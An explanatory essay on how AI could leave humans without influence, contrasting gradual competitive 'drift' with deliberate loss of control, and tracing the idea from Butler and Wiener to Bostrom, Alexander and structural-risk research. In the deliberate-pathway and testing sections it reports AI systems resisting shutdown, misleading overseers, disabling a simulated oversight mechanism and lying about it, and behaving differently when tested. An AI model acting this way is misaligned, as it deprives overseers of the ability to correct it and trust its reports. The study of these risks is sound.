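# Whether AI development could leave humans out of account through ignorance and greed rather than malice

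## The question, and the two ways humans could stop mattering

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosis and planning. Since the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, companies have sold general-purpose systems that handle many of these tasks, and the systems keep improving. One question for researchers who study AI's dangers is whether people could lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, traces this concern back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Experts still disagree widely, with some thinking loss of control implausible and others thinking it likely enough to merit attention, given that the worst outcomes include the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

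Most of that discussion concerns machines that act against people. A less familiar worry is that people could lose their influence because companies, governments and individuals hand one task after another to machines, each for a sensible reason, without anyone wanting the overall result. In this account, the developers and buyers bear no ill will, but they do not understand what they are building well enough, and they want the money or cannot afford to go without it. Whether such ignorance and greed could be enough to produce this result depends a good deal on how the two words are defined.

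### What it means to matter

Human relevance is the degree to which economies, states, cultures and AI systems depend on people and respond to what people want. Either the dependence or the responsiveness can fail without the other.

One possibility is that humans stop mattering to institutions. A firm needs workers and an army needs soldiers, so people who can withhold their work have some leverage, even over bosses and rulers who care nothing for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave the worry its usual name, argues that institutions have served people partly because they relied on human participation. Jan Kulveit told CBS News (*The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, October 2026) that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight.

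Humans could also stop mattering because of the goals that developers build into AI systems, on purpose or by accident. A system that plans ranks its possible actions by some criterion. If that criterion includes people's welfare, people count even where nobody needs their labour. Otherwise, their welfare affects the system's choices only when it happens to help or hinder something the criterion does include.

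Humans could stop mattering in either way without the other. One powerful AI system could have a harmful goal in an economy that still depends heavily on human workers, and owners could have no use for workers even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Losing one kind of relevance might even be tolerable if humans kept the other. Some machine-run futures could look like a utopia, with benevolent systems caring for happy people.

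Such people would be comfortable, but they might not be in control of anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. On this definition, enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it. Much of the older discussion assumes that either humans or machines must hold control, so it does not easily account for cases in which humans lose it and nothing else gains it.

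### The drift pathway

In the drift pathway, humans lose their relevance through many separate decisions, none of them intended to have that result. CBS News gives the example of a factory. You run Hammer Co., which employs line workers, managers, salespeople and accountants. A technology company starts selling Hammer Bots, robots that make hammers far faster than your staff. It also sells AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to run the office. Both cost much less than people. You do not want to lay anyone off, since you see your workers around town and have known their families for years. Then a competitor buys the bots. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and do not care who made it, so you have to "compete or die", and you replace all your staff.

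The owner faces competitive pressure, which is the loss of business, money or security that an actor suffers by keeping people in roles that rivals have automated. This pressure also exists outside markets. An army whose enemy lets AI make battlefield decisions comes under pressure to do the same, because human deliberation is slower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose.

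One empty factory proves little, because machines have emptied workshops before and people on the whole grew richer. The argument depends on the next step, where CBS News makes the strong assumption that the same thing happens in every company and every job, so that no other trade takes the workers in. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while humans still did the nursing and plumbing, nurses and plumbers would keep some leverage. CBS News also does not explain where customers would get the money for hammers once nobody earns a wage.

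*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches what might happen if AI progress continues. A financial firm's AI traders beat the human ones, and a politician's AI advisers win elections. Others copy these early adopters because they succeed. Later, a corporate board tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the software behind key services well enough to change it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same dependence as self-reinforcing, because once AI-managed operations set the pace, a firm needs still more AI to keep up, while its people lose the skills they would need to take back control.

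Every system in this sequence could have intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what its operator wants. The Hammer Bots have it, since their owner wants cheap hammers and they make them. The problem is what operators ask for. A business optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, such as clicks or profit. While Hammer Co. employed half the town, its profit was loosely tied to the town's welfare, because it could not make a profit without paying wages that supported the town. With the bots in place, profit can rise while the town gets nothing. Similarly, media companies could use AI systems to produce ever more addictive entertainment, which would attract clicks without making the audience better off.

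80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of this is, and mentions the obvious reply that advanced AI might help people navigate the problem it creates.

### The deliberate pathway

In the deliberate pathway, humans lose control because AI systems pursue goals of their own and act strategically to gain or keep power. The standard example is a highly capable machine whose sole goal is to fetch coffee. Its overseer can switch it off, and the *International AI Safety Report* quotes one researcher: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." The machine therefore has an incentive to make the switch hard to reach or to mislead the person who might press it.

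Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, put the incentive as an inequality. Write *V* for the value that the system's decision criterion assigns, on average, to a course of action, given everything that has happened so far. The criterion favours staying on when

*V*(keep running) > *V*(accept interruption).

For the coffee machine, *V* is just the probability that the coffee arrives. If the machine succeeds nine times in ten when left alone and never after somebody has switched it off, the comparison is 0.9 against 0. The calculation includes neither dislike of the overseer nor the overseer's welfare. But if a second, equally good machine would take over the errand, the probability is 0.9 either way, and the first machine has no reason to resist being switched off. The same is true if the criterion gives enough weight to accepting an authorised shutdown. Sienicki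 and Sienicki add that an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system would recognise it or be able to act on it.

Probably nobody would build a machine with such a goal on purpose. Developers train AI systems largely by trial and error, reinforcing the behaviour that human judges approve of, and human judges make mistakes. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, a blog essay, argues that people will therefore sometimes reward deception, and so unknowingly train systems to deceive them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study that supports the first part of this argument. When people gave feedback on a system's text summaries under time pressure, the summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often contained fake quotations that the raters took for real ones. The raters' approval was the proxy for accuracy, which was what people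 cared about. The study shows that ordinary training can produce persuasive falsehoods, but it doesn't show that such training can produce a system that plans to stay in power.

The coffee machine also shows why malice and intent need separating. An indifferent system has no malice, or wish to harm people, but it may still plan against them because they stand between it and its goal. The absence of malice therefore does not by itself indicate drift, since it fits both pathways, and the humans may be equally innocent of bad intentions in either one. The pathways differ in whether some AI system acts strategically against human control.

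*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares several related distinctions that researchers have drawn: active or passive, intentional or unintentional, sudden or accumulating. Passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI systems because the systems decide too fast or because people trust them, is close to drift but narrower. The owner of Hammer Co. might inspect the bots every morning and understand them perfectly, and the town would still have lost its bargaining power. Speed doesn't reliably identify drift either, because automation could hit whole sectors at once and a scheming system might wait for years.

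People may also misuse AI deliberately, for instance by instructing a capable system to do harm; the explanation then starts with somebody's harmful aim.

### Kinds of ignorance, kinds of greed

"Ignorance" can mean not knowing what a system has learned, and this is the kind that matters most for the deliberate pathway. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. Its behaviour during training could not have shown whether it had learned to get the coin or to go to that spot. The problem is worse in large models, because they spread what they have learned over billions or trillions of numerical parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

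A hammer manufacturer could know exactly what its own bots do and still have no idea what happens when ten thousand other firms buy bots too. This is a different kind of ignorance, and better inspection of any one system will not fix it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations in which choices that look reasonable locally combine to undermine safety. Researchers have so far mostly measured local effects. In one clinical study, for example, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without help had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it highly speculative whether such losses could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold. Because methods to detect such aggregate effects are lacking, the absence of warnings is weaker evidence that they are not happening.

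People can also be ignorant because they don't look. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, even though they had the information they needed and the effort was small. Outsiders who want to check on AI companies have a harder task, because developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal test results to themselves. Inside a company, though, not looking is often a decision about cost, and ignorance then begins to overlap with greed.

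Greed, too, takes more than one form. One is knowing disregard, where an actor sees the harm coming and goes ahead because somebody else will bear it. This is easiest when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, since private firms then have little reason to pay for prevention. Another is the need to keep up with rivals, which drives the owner of Hammer Co. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk can lose ground to firms that put speed first. For example, a developer that holds back a model for further testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

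A rough way to tell the motives apart is to ask what the actor would do if every competitor agreed to stop. The hammer-maker would gladly keep the staff, while a firm that disregards harm would carry on and enjoy the extra sales. A rule that binds all hammer-makers therefore frees the reluctant owner, but the indifferent firm has to be made to pay for the damage. In practice, the two are hard to distinguish from outside. A company that claims its rivals leave it no choice may be telling the truth or making an excuse, and its product looks the same either way. Competition also does not always push towards danger, since legal liability and customers' preference for reliable products can push firms towards safety.

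### What a test of one model can show

Most leading developers now test new models for abilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving people or evading monitoring. In one laboratory experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Experiments like this bear directly on the deliberate pathway, though their main weakness is that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

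Testing an AI system does not reveal drift. Suppose a Hammer Bot tells the truth, accepts shutdown and has no hidden aims. It would honestly pass every test, and the factory would still have no human workers. Detecting drift requires facts about the system's surroundings, such as how many firms have replaced their staff and whether the former workers have kept any money, skills or political influence with which to push back. Proposals for dealing with drift therefore tend to begin with indicators of how much work, and in which jobs, people are ceding to AI. These indicators can miss a scheming system, because employment figures could look healthy while it waited for a chance to act.

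The pathways can also reinforce each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of a system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do if it had bad goals: how critical the processes it touches are, what resources and channels it can access, and what its operators permit it to do. Long periods of profitable delegation tend to increase all three. If a system is misaligned, firms that handed over their operations to save money will already have given it much of the access and authority it would otherwise have had to scheme for.

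Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the machines. Disempowerment here means being unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Anyone who claims that drift could be permanent has to explain why those options would disappear. In the case of Hammer Co., that means explaining why the owner could not hire people again even if the town and every competitor wanted it.

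## 1863 to 2016: Early arguments that machines could make people dispensable

### Machines that need looking after

The idea that people might come to depend on machines they could no longer give up is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that applied the theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. Cellarius was Samuel Butler, a young English settler who later became a novelist. Butler had got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas.

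Butler argued that machines descend from earlier machines, as the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He thought usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for living things, so people keep breeding machines for more power and for the ability to regulate themselves. He expected that people would eventually become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

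Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat their animals, because the machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and above all build new ones. He saw that this need, on which the kindness entirely depended, would last only until machines could reproduce without help. He thought people would be delighted to bring that about, because "man's interest lies in that direction". He put the day far off and did not say what would become of the kindness afterwards. His comparison with animals suggests it might not last, since a farmer whose horse no longer works needs some other reason to feed it.

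Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. He says that if readers think this is impossible, they prove that their servitude has already begun. The argument is partly a joke, and it skips a step. People can't give up agriculture either, but few people would conclude that their crops govern them. Butler shows how dependence on machines could grow out of many small conveniences, but not how that dependence would lead to machines governing people.

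### Nothing left to sell

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that computers had turned Butler's metaphor into a practical problem. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that a machine has most of the economic properties of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. Men with picks already could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected computers to devalue the human brain in the same way, at least for its more routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

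A little arithmetic makes the claim clearer. Suppose a steam shovel moves a cubic metre of earth for 10 cents and a strong man moves ten cubic metres a day. No employer will pay him more than a dollar a day, and if food and lodging cost two dollars he cannot take the job even if somebody offers it. In general, a person can live by a task only while

*q* × *c* ≥ *s*,

where *q* is how much of it the person does in a day, *c* is what a machine charges for each unit, and *s* is the cost of staying alive for a day. Being worse than the machine is therefore survivable, up to a point. It is also possible to switch to a task where *c* is still high, which is what many labourers did once the shovels arrived. Wiener's conclusion requires the inequality to fail for every task that an average person could learn. He did not argue for that. He asked his readers to take the second revolution "as accomplished"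 and described what would follow.

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, wrote in 1982 that human labour might lose its age-old place as the principal factor of production. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reproduces the passage. He made the case more fully in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Leontief argued that the machines of the steam age replaced muscle but still needed people to guide them, so demand for mental work rose, and wages rose with it for two hundred years. Computers, he argued, replace the guidance as well, so a machine can in principle take over any job that a worker does by following specific instructions.

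In a comparison that people still quote, he then wrote that promising displaced workers that some other industry must have a place for them is as invalid as promising it to the horses that lost their jobs to the tractor. Lower wages would only delay the displacement. A farmer could have put off the switch to tractors by cutting the horses' oats, but only for a while. Tractors keep improving and horses need a minimum amount of food, so in the terms used above, *c* can keep falling but *s* cannot.

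Leontief also explained why the statistics might hide the change. Suppose a telephone exchange handles the same number of calls every year while automatic switchboards replace its 1,500 operators. Calls per operator, a measure of labour productivity, rise each year, become enormous when one operator remains, and go to infinity when she leaves. Employment figures can also hide the change, because people spend more of their money on services as they grow richer, and the new service jobs offset the ones that computers remove. He expected this effect to weaken as services approached 60 to 90 per cent of all output.

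The usual objection is historical. *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, which treats Leontief with respect, recalls that the machines the Luddites smashed in the early 1800s went on to lift the mass of humanity above subsistence for the first time. Leontief agreed about the past but denied that it was a guide to the future. His own chapter gives a better reason to doubt his comparison of workers with horses, because he thought machines could never replace creative imagination, which horses lack. The comparison fails if he was right and many people can earn a living from their imagination. If machines acquire imagination too, his case is stronger than he thought.

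Leontief argued that the market, left alone, would deal with surplus workers as efficiently as it had dealt with surplus horses. But he said the outcome would have been very different if horses had been able to vote, and Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture. Because people can vote, he proposed shorter working weeks, longer holidays, earlier retirement and incomes paid from outside the market. He did not ask whether a government would keep obeying voters whose work nobody needed any more.

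Wiener had relied on something similar. His answer was a society built on values other than buying and selling, which he thought would take planning and struggle. He took his warning to American trade union officials, who were sympathetic but, he felt, quite unprepared for such large questions. In a 1949 text that went unpublished at the time, and that Markoff later described in the New York Times, he warned that automatic factories, combined with the way the existing factory system valued human beings, would bring an industrial revolution "of unmitigated cruelty". The outcome therefore depended on how human beings were valued, but Wiener had no theory of where that valuation came from or what might change it.

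### The wrong purpose, carried out too fast

Twelve years after *Cybernetics*, Wiener described a danger unrelated to wages. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the belief that machines must stay under their makers' control because they can only do what their makers put into them. After ten to twenty hours of play, draughts programs of the day could already beat the people who had programmed them. Those people might eventually work out why a program had made a given move, but perhaps only long after the game was over. Wiener's point was that control depends on feedback, which is useless if it arrives too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall despite having brakes.

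Speed becomes dangerous when the machine also has the wrong instructions. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A worse case is a machine that has learned to fight wars from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the expense of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that it has "the purpose which we really desire".

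This anticipates the deliberate pathway more than drift, although the bottle factory just keeps making bottles, without scheming or resisting anybody. The two examples also differ in a way Wiener did not discuss. The bottle factory's mistake hurts its owner, so he goes out of business and his rivals learn to program their factories better. Nothing corrects the war machine in time. And once Hammer Co. has its bots, the owner profits while the town is harmed, so market competition spreads the practice instead of correcting it. A wrong purpose is most dangerous when the error is irreversible or the harm falls on somebody else.

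Wiener also did not explain why sensible people would start a machine they could not stop. He came close in 1948, when he argued that it would be futile for scientists like himself to hold back their discoveries, since that would only hand the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. He applied this argument from competition to research, not to the use of the machines.

### Drifting, without a seizure of power

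In April 2000, *Wired* magazine brought these worries to a wide audience by publishing *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. His chief concern was that these technologies could copy themselves and so get out of control.

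The passage in Joy's article that matters most for the drift pathway comes from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy quotes it from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and later writers sometimes credit it to Joy or Kurzweil. Afflictor's *A Bomb Is Blown Up Only Once* recounts that Joy despised the violence and was disturbed to find that he agreed with some of the reasoning.

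Kaczynski asks the reader to assume that machines do everything better than people. He thinks people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions gave better results. Society would grow so complicated that no person could make the decisions that kept it running. People could not then switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide. He does not claim that humanity would choose to hand over power or that the machines would seize it. In an alternative version, a small elite controls the large systems and everyone else becomes superfluous. The elite might kill the rest, persuade them to have fewer children, or keep them comfortable and occupied, much as people keep pets.

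Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, read the article to find out who the "us" in its title was and was disappointed. The question is fair, because the answer differs between the two versions. Nobody is in control if everyone depends on the machines, but if there is an elite, its members have more control than anyone has ever had, and the title is true only of everyone else.

The first version describes drift almost completely, with no malice on either side. Its weakness is the phrase about better results. If the results stay good for the people who live with them, those people have lost control of events and little else, and some would accept that trade. The harm begins when what the machines achieve differs from what people want, and Kaczynski gives no reason why it would. He also doesn't explain why a town or a country that preferred slower, human decisions could not keep making them.

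Joy wanted scientists to give up research into self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. They disagreed about whether anybody could stop, which depends on what happens to those who do. Joy hints at an answer when he quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined a completely free market in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space. The industries would bid up the price of everything people need to live, without any hostility toward them.

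### Competition as the cause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that hint into an argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He disputed the assumption that evolution tends towards more valuable forms of life by describing two scenarios in which technology keeps advancing while everything worth having gradually disappears.

In one scenario, people have learned to copy their minds into computers, and a mind can rent separate modules for arithmetic, language and eventually managing its own life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more efficiently and earn more. Minds that insist on doing their own thinking are gradually displaced by more efficient rivals. Eventually the modules may do business with one another without together forming a conscious person.

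In Bostrom's other scenario, the competitors may well be conscious, but they have no fun. Humour, music, friendship and play take time. They may have evolved partly as ways to show off to mates and allies, and in another environment their benefits might no longer justify the time they take. Agents that drop them and work without pause would then reproduce faster than agents that keep them.

The disadvantage need not be large. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on parties and grows by 9%. After a century the second group has 29% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries about 1%, even though no one has attacked it or taken anything from it.

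In the same figures, the party-going group also becomes more than five thousand times richer in its first century. Its share of influence shrinks, which later writers call relative disempowerment, but it stays very well off. For the argument to reach absolute disempowerment, where people can no longer meet their basic needs, the two groups must also want the same scarce things, such as land or energy, so that the richer group can outbid the poorer. Moravec had already included that condition. Bostrom's own remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could tax or forbid the winning strategies. It might be a democratic world government or something much less attractive.

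Ten years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of economic miracles and intricate machinery in which no conscious being remains to benefit. He called it "a Disneyland without children". A visitor who looked only at its output would think it was thriving. The image is about value more than power, though, since a world full of happy machines would avoid this outcome but could still have no use for humans.

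That summer, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the most widely read account of the same mechanism. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) takes the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for outcomes that everyone helps to produce and nobody wants. *Notes on Moloch*, a reader's summary, says that incentives, not agents, create existing systems. Alexander's example is Las Vegas, which exists because of a known quirk in how human brains respond to rewards.

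One of his cases comes with numbers. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and in clean water each makes $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so with a thousand polluters nobody makes anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, they all make $700. Now suppose that *n* farms have switched theirs off. Then

profit without a filter = 1,000 − *n*, and profit with a filter = 700 − *n*.

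A farmer who switches off saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, whatever the others do. So they all switch off and end up with nothing. Each farmer can understand this and still have no better choice on his own. Butler and Kaczynski had left out this reason why people keep doing something they can see will hurt them, which is that whoever stops first bears the loss alone.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish people, and that a small change, to 95% selfish, might be enough for niceness to win. On one reading, this means that each fish farmer counts every dollar his neighbours lose as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter still gains him $299, while the harm to the other 999 farms now counts for only about $50. He would have to care about his neighbours roughly six times as much before he left the filter on. A little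 decency may work better in other ways, for instance if neighbours refuse to deal with a polluter, and real communities often manage their lakes this way. This is harder when the polluter is in another country, and harder still if the farmer is a program that nobody has trained to give weight to its neighbours' losses.

### Companies that need no people

Alexander returned to the subject in 2016 with *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex. He had earlier suggested, in a review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, that an economy could drift away from people entirely. *Ascended Economy?* starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to feed their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the chain a mother wants to drive her child to football practice. The company pursues profit, but the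 people around it have ordinary human aims.

He then removes the people one at a time. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and business software replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the mother drops out too. If the same thing happens everywhere, the economy can keep opening mines and building factories, and appear to grow, without serving anyone.

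The last step is the hard one, since companies need customers. Alexander answers that companies could be each other's customers. One could buy steel to make mining robots, and another could buy the robots to produce steel. He gives no figures, but if a robot took two tonnes of steel to build and helped produce three before it wore out, the pair could sustain itself and grow by half with each generation of robots, without any human buyers. Other researchers later called this kind of network a "production web".

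Alexander raised the main objection to this himself. The first companies could sell only to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of trade ought to end in something that a person wants. Every chain of ownership ought likewise to end in a human shareholder. A rich person could pay to set up the steel-and-robot loop but would have no reason to. A commenter named Graeme added that even if most people became obsolete within a few years, the few million who owned the first AI systems would remain as extremely wealthy consumers.

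Alexander could see only a few ways round this. A loop might form by accident, as when two pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Or the chain might grow so long that it drifted from its purpose. If there are a hundred layers between a mine and a consumer, and each preserves 99% of the purpose passed to it, only about 37% of the original purpose remains. He also mentioned a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to support mathematics for ever, but such a charity would have only as much influence as its share of the money. None of these possibilities shows that people would lose most of the economy. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably break out of a laboratory long before anyone could build an economy around it.

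He was more worried about control. A company already looks for loopholes in rules that cost it money, and one without human managers would have only the scruples someone had programmed into it. Regulating business would then become the same problem as making AI safe, which he regarded as very hard. People could still own the economy on paper but be unable to make it do what they wanted.

The steel company in the loop is neither hostile nor friendly to people. Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts in San Diego, had already written about such indifference in *Outing A.I.*, a 2015 New York Times article. He suggested that we may fear a machine to which we are irrelevant even more than one that wants to kill us: "Worse than being seen as an enemy is not being seen at all." Bratton was criticizing the vanity of assuming that a true AI must resemble us and care about us, and he did not explain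 how AI might come to disregard people. A critical reply in the journal boundary 2 accused writers who invoke alien minds of using one piece of science fiction to support another.

Being overlooked can be better or worse than having an enemy, depending on the circumstances. An enemy has to take account of what you can do, so you may be able to threaten it or offer it terms. You have nothing to bargain with if the other side neither needs nor fears you. But it also has no reason to seek you out, and people could live beside it quite safely as long as it didn't want their land.

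### What was still missing in 2016

By 2016 these writers had assembled most of an argument. Machines could push wages below the cost of living, people could come to depend on decisions they no longer understood, and competition would keep anyone from stopping first. Formal models of wages and selection came later. The larger gap was that almost all of these writers assumed that institutions serve people without explaining why. The argument depends on whether automation removes the reason they do.

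Leontief assumed that voters would keep their power over Congress. In 2016, Alexander hoped that governments and charities might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, but he did not ask what would make them do so. He pointed out that all companies descend from human demand, but that origin does not constrain what they do later, since a company founded to sell bread can end up selling weapons if that is more profitable.

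In 1863, Butler argued that machines would treat people kindly because they would need us, but he never applied this idea to employers or governments. Alexander applied it to companies in *Meditations on Moloch*. He argued that markets had protected human values partly because companies needed people as workers and customers, and that someone with no useful work and no wages would be neither.

Leontief did not extend this to the state or to culture. A government may provide schools and hospitals because it needs healthy taxpayers and soldiers, because voters can remove it, or because officials believe they should. If the government acts mainly from its need for taxpayers and soldiers, elections might go on for years after automation had made them ineffective. If votes or beliefs are enough, his shorter week and public incomes could work even in a country where no one had a job. Nobody had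 yet tried to separate these reasons, or to work out how losing one would affect the others.

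## 2019 to 2021: Harm that no single actor intends

### Neither accident nor misuse

By the late 2010s, governments had begun writing national plans for AI, and analysts mostly sorted its dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using a system unethically, for example to send millions of fraudulent emails. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Hammer Co. fits neither category, because its robots work as intended and its owner does nothing that most of his customers would call wrong.

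Political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the categories of misuse and accident direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Their counterexample is the First World War. Europe's railways worked as designed, but on one reading, which historians still debate, their interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, so governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves helped to start a war.

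Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed looking at structure as well. Structural risk comes from the incentives and interactions among actors, not from one actor's malice or one system's fault. A danger is structural if it would have been about the same had one person been kinder or more careful. In Alexander's example of a thousand polluting fish farmers, if one farmer stopped polluting, each of the others would save only a dollar a month. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

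AI can increase the pressure on people to act dangerously. If it helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system fired anything. The people who build AI can also come under pressure. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

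The Uber case also shows that structural risk overlaps with the other two categories. The crash was an accident, and the engineers' decision was reckless. The pressure on them doesn't excuse that decision, but it is a reason to expect other engineers in the same position to make similar ones.

In 2020 Dafoe took the idea further, pointing to the combustion engine. It brought urban sprawl, bombers and climate change, but it is hard to name anyone whose better behaviour would have prevented them. He also generalised the familiar worry that developers in a race will skimp on safety. He argued that competitors have a reason to give up anything people value if keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. He called this value erosion and traced the idea to Bostrom's 2004 essay.

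A reader objected that competition can also improve safety, and that the real trouble is harm to third parties. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help anyone win. He suggested measuring competitive pressure by how much a little more effort improves an actor's chances if everyone else's effort stays the same. For example, a developer competing for a $100 million prize might consider moving $1 million from testing to speed. In a close race, this might raise its chance of winning by five percentage points, which is worth $5 million. With a long lead, it might add half a point, worth $500,000, and the developer would do better to keep testing, so two developers with the same morals can behave quite differently. Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but he thought competitors would take more risk in a close race even if they bore all of it themselves.

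### A crash with nobody in charge

A real case had already occurred in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official account by the staffs of two US market regulators. In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell put the temporary loss at over $1 trillion and use this "flash crash" to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, the first of six risk types in their classification.

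The regulators traced the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume is normally a fair guide to the number of buyers, but that afternoon trading programs inflated it by rapidly buying the same contracts from one another and selling them on. In a passage that Mother Jones (2010) reproduced, the regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such an algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, although no new investor has arrived.

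In thirteen minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Meanwhile, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold a net 80,000 or more and bought about 50,000. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the day's trading records, found that the 16 high-frequency traders in this market behaved much as they had on the preceding days. Other firms had set safety thresholds at which their programs stopped trading. These thresholds protected the individual firms but together removed buyers from a falling market.

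The crash did involve some deliberate wrongdoing. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, admitted that he had placed large sell orders that day which he meant to cancel, in order to move the price. They made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book, according to the futures regulator's announcement, the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Fortune (2016) adds that broader circumstances clearly mattered too, and that the exchange contested the official account of what had triggered the fall. The court found that Sarao had manipulated the same market on at least twelve days between 2010 and 2014. Only one of those days became famous as Flash Crash Day, which suggests that the crash also depended heavily on the surrounding conditions.

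People could reverse this crash. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on the exchange's behalf that its software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., after the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, so that buyers could return. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buying picked up and prices stabilised. Critch and Russell credit human intervention. No human could have reacted in half a second, though, so the first intervention was a rule that people had written beforehand, followed by buying from investors who had money and opinions of their own.

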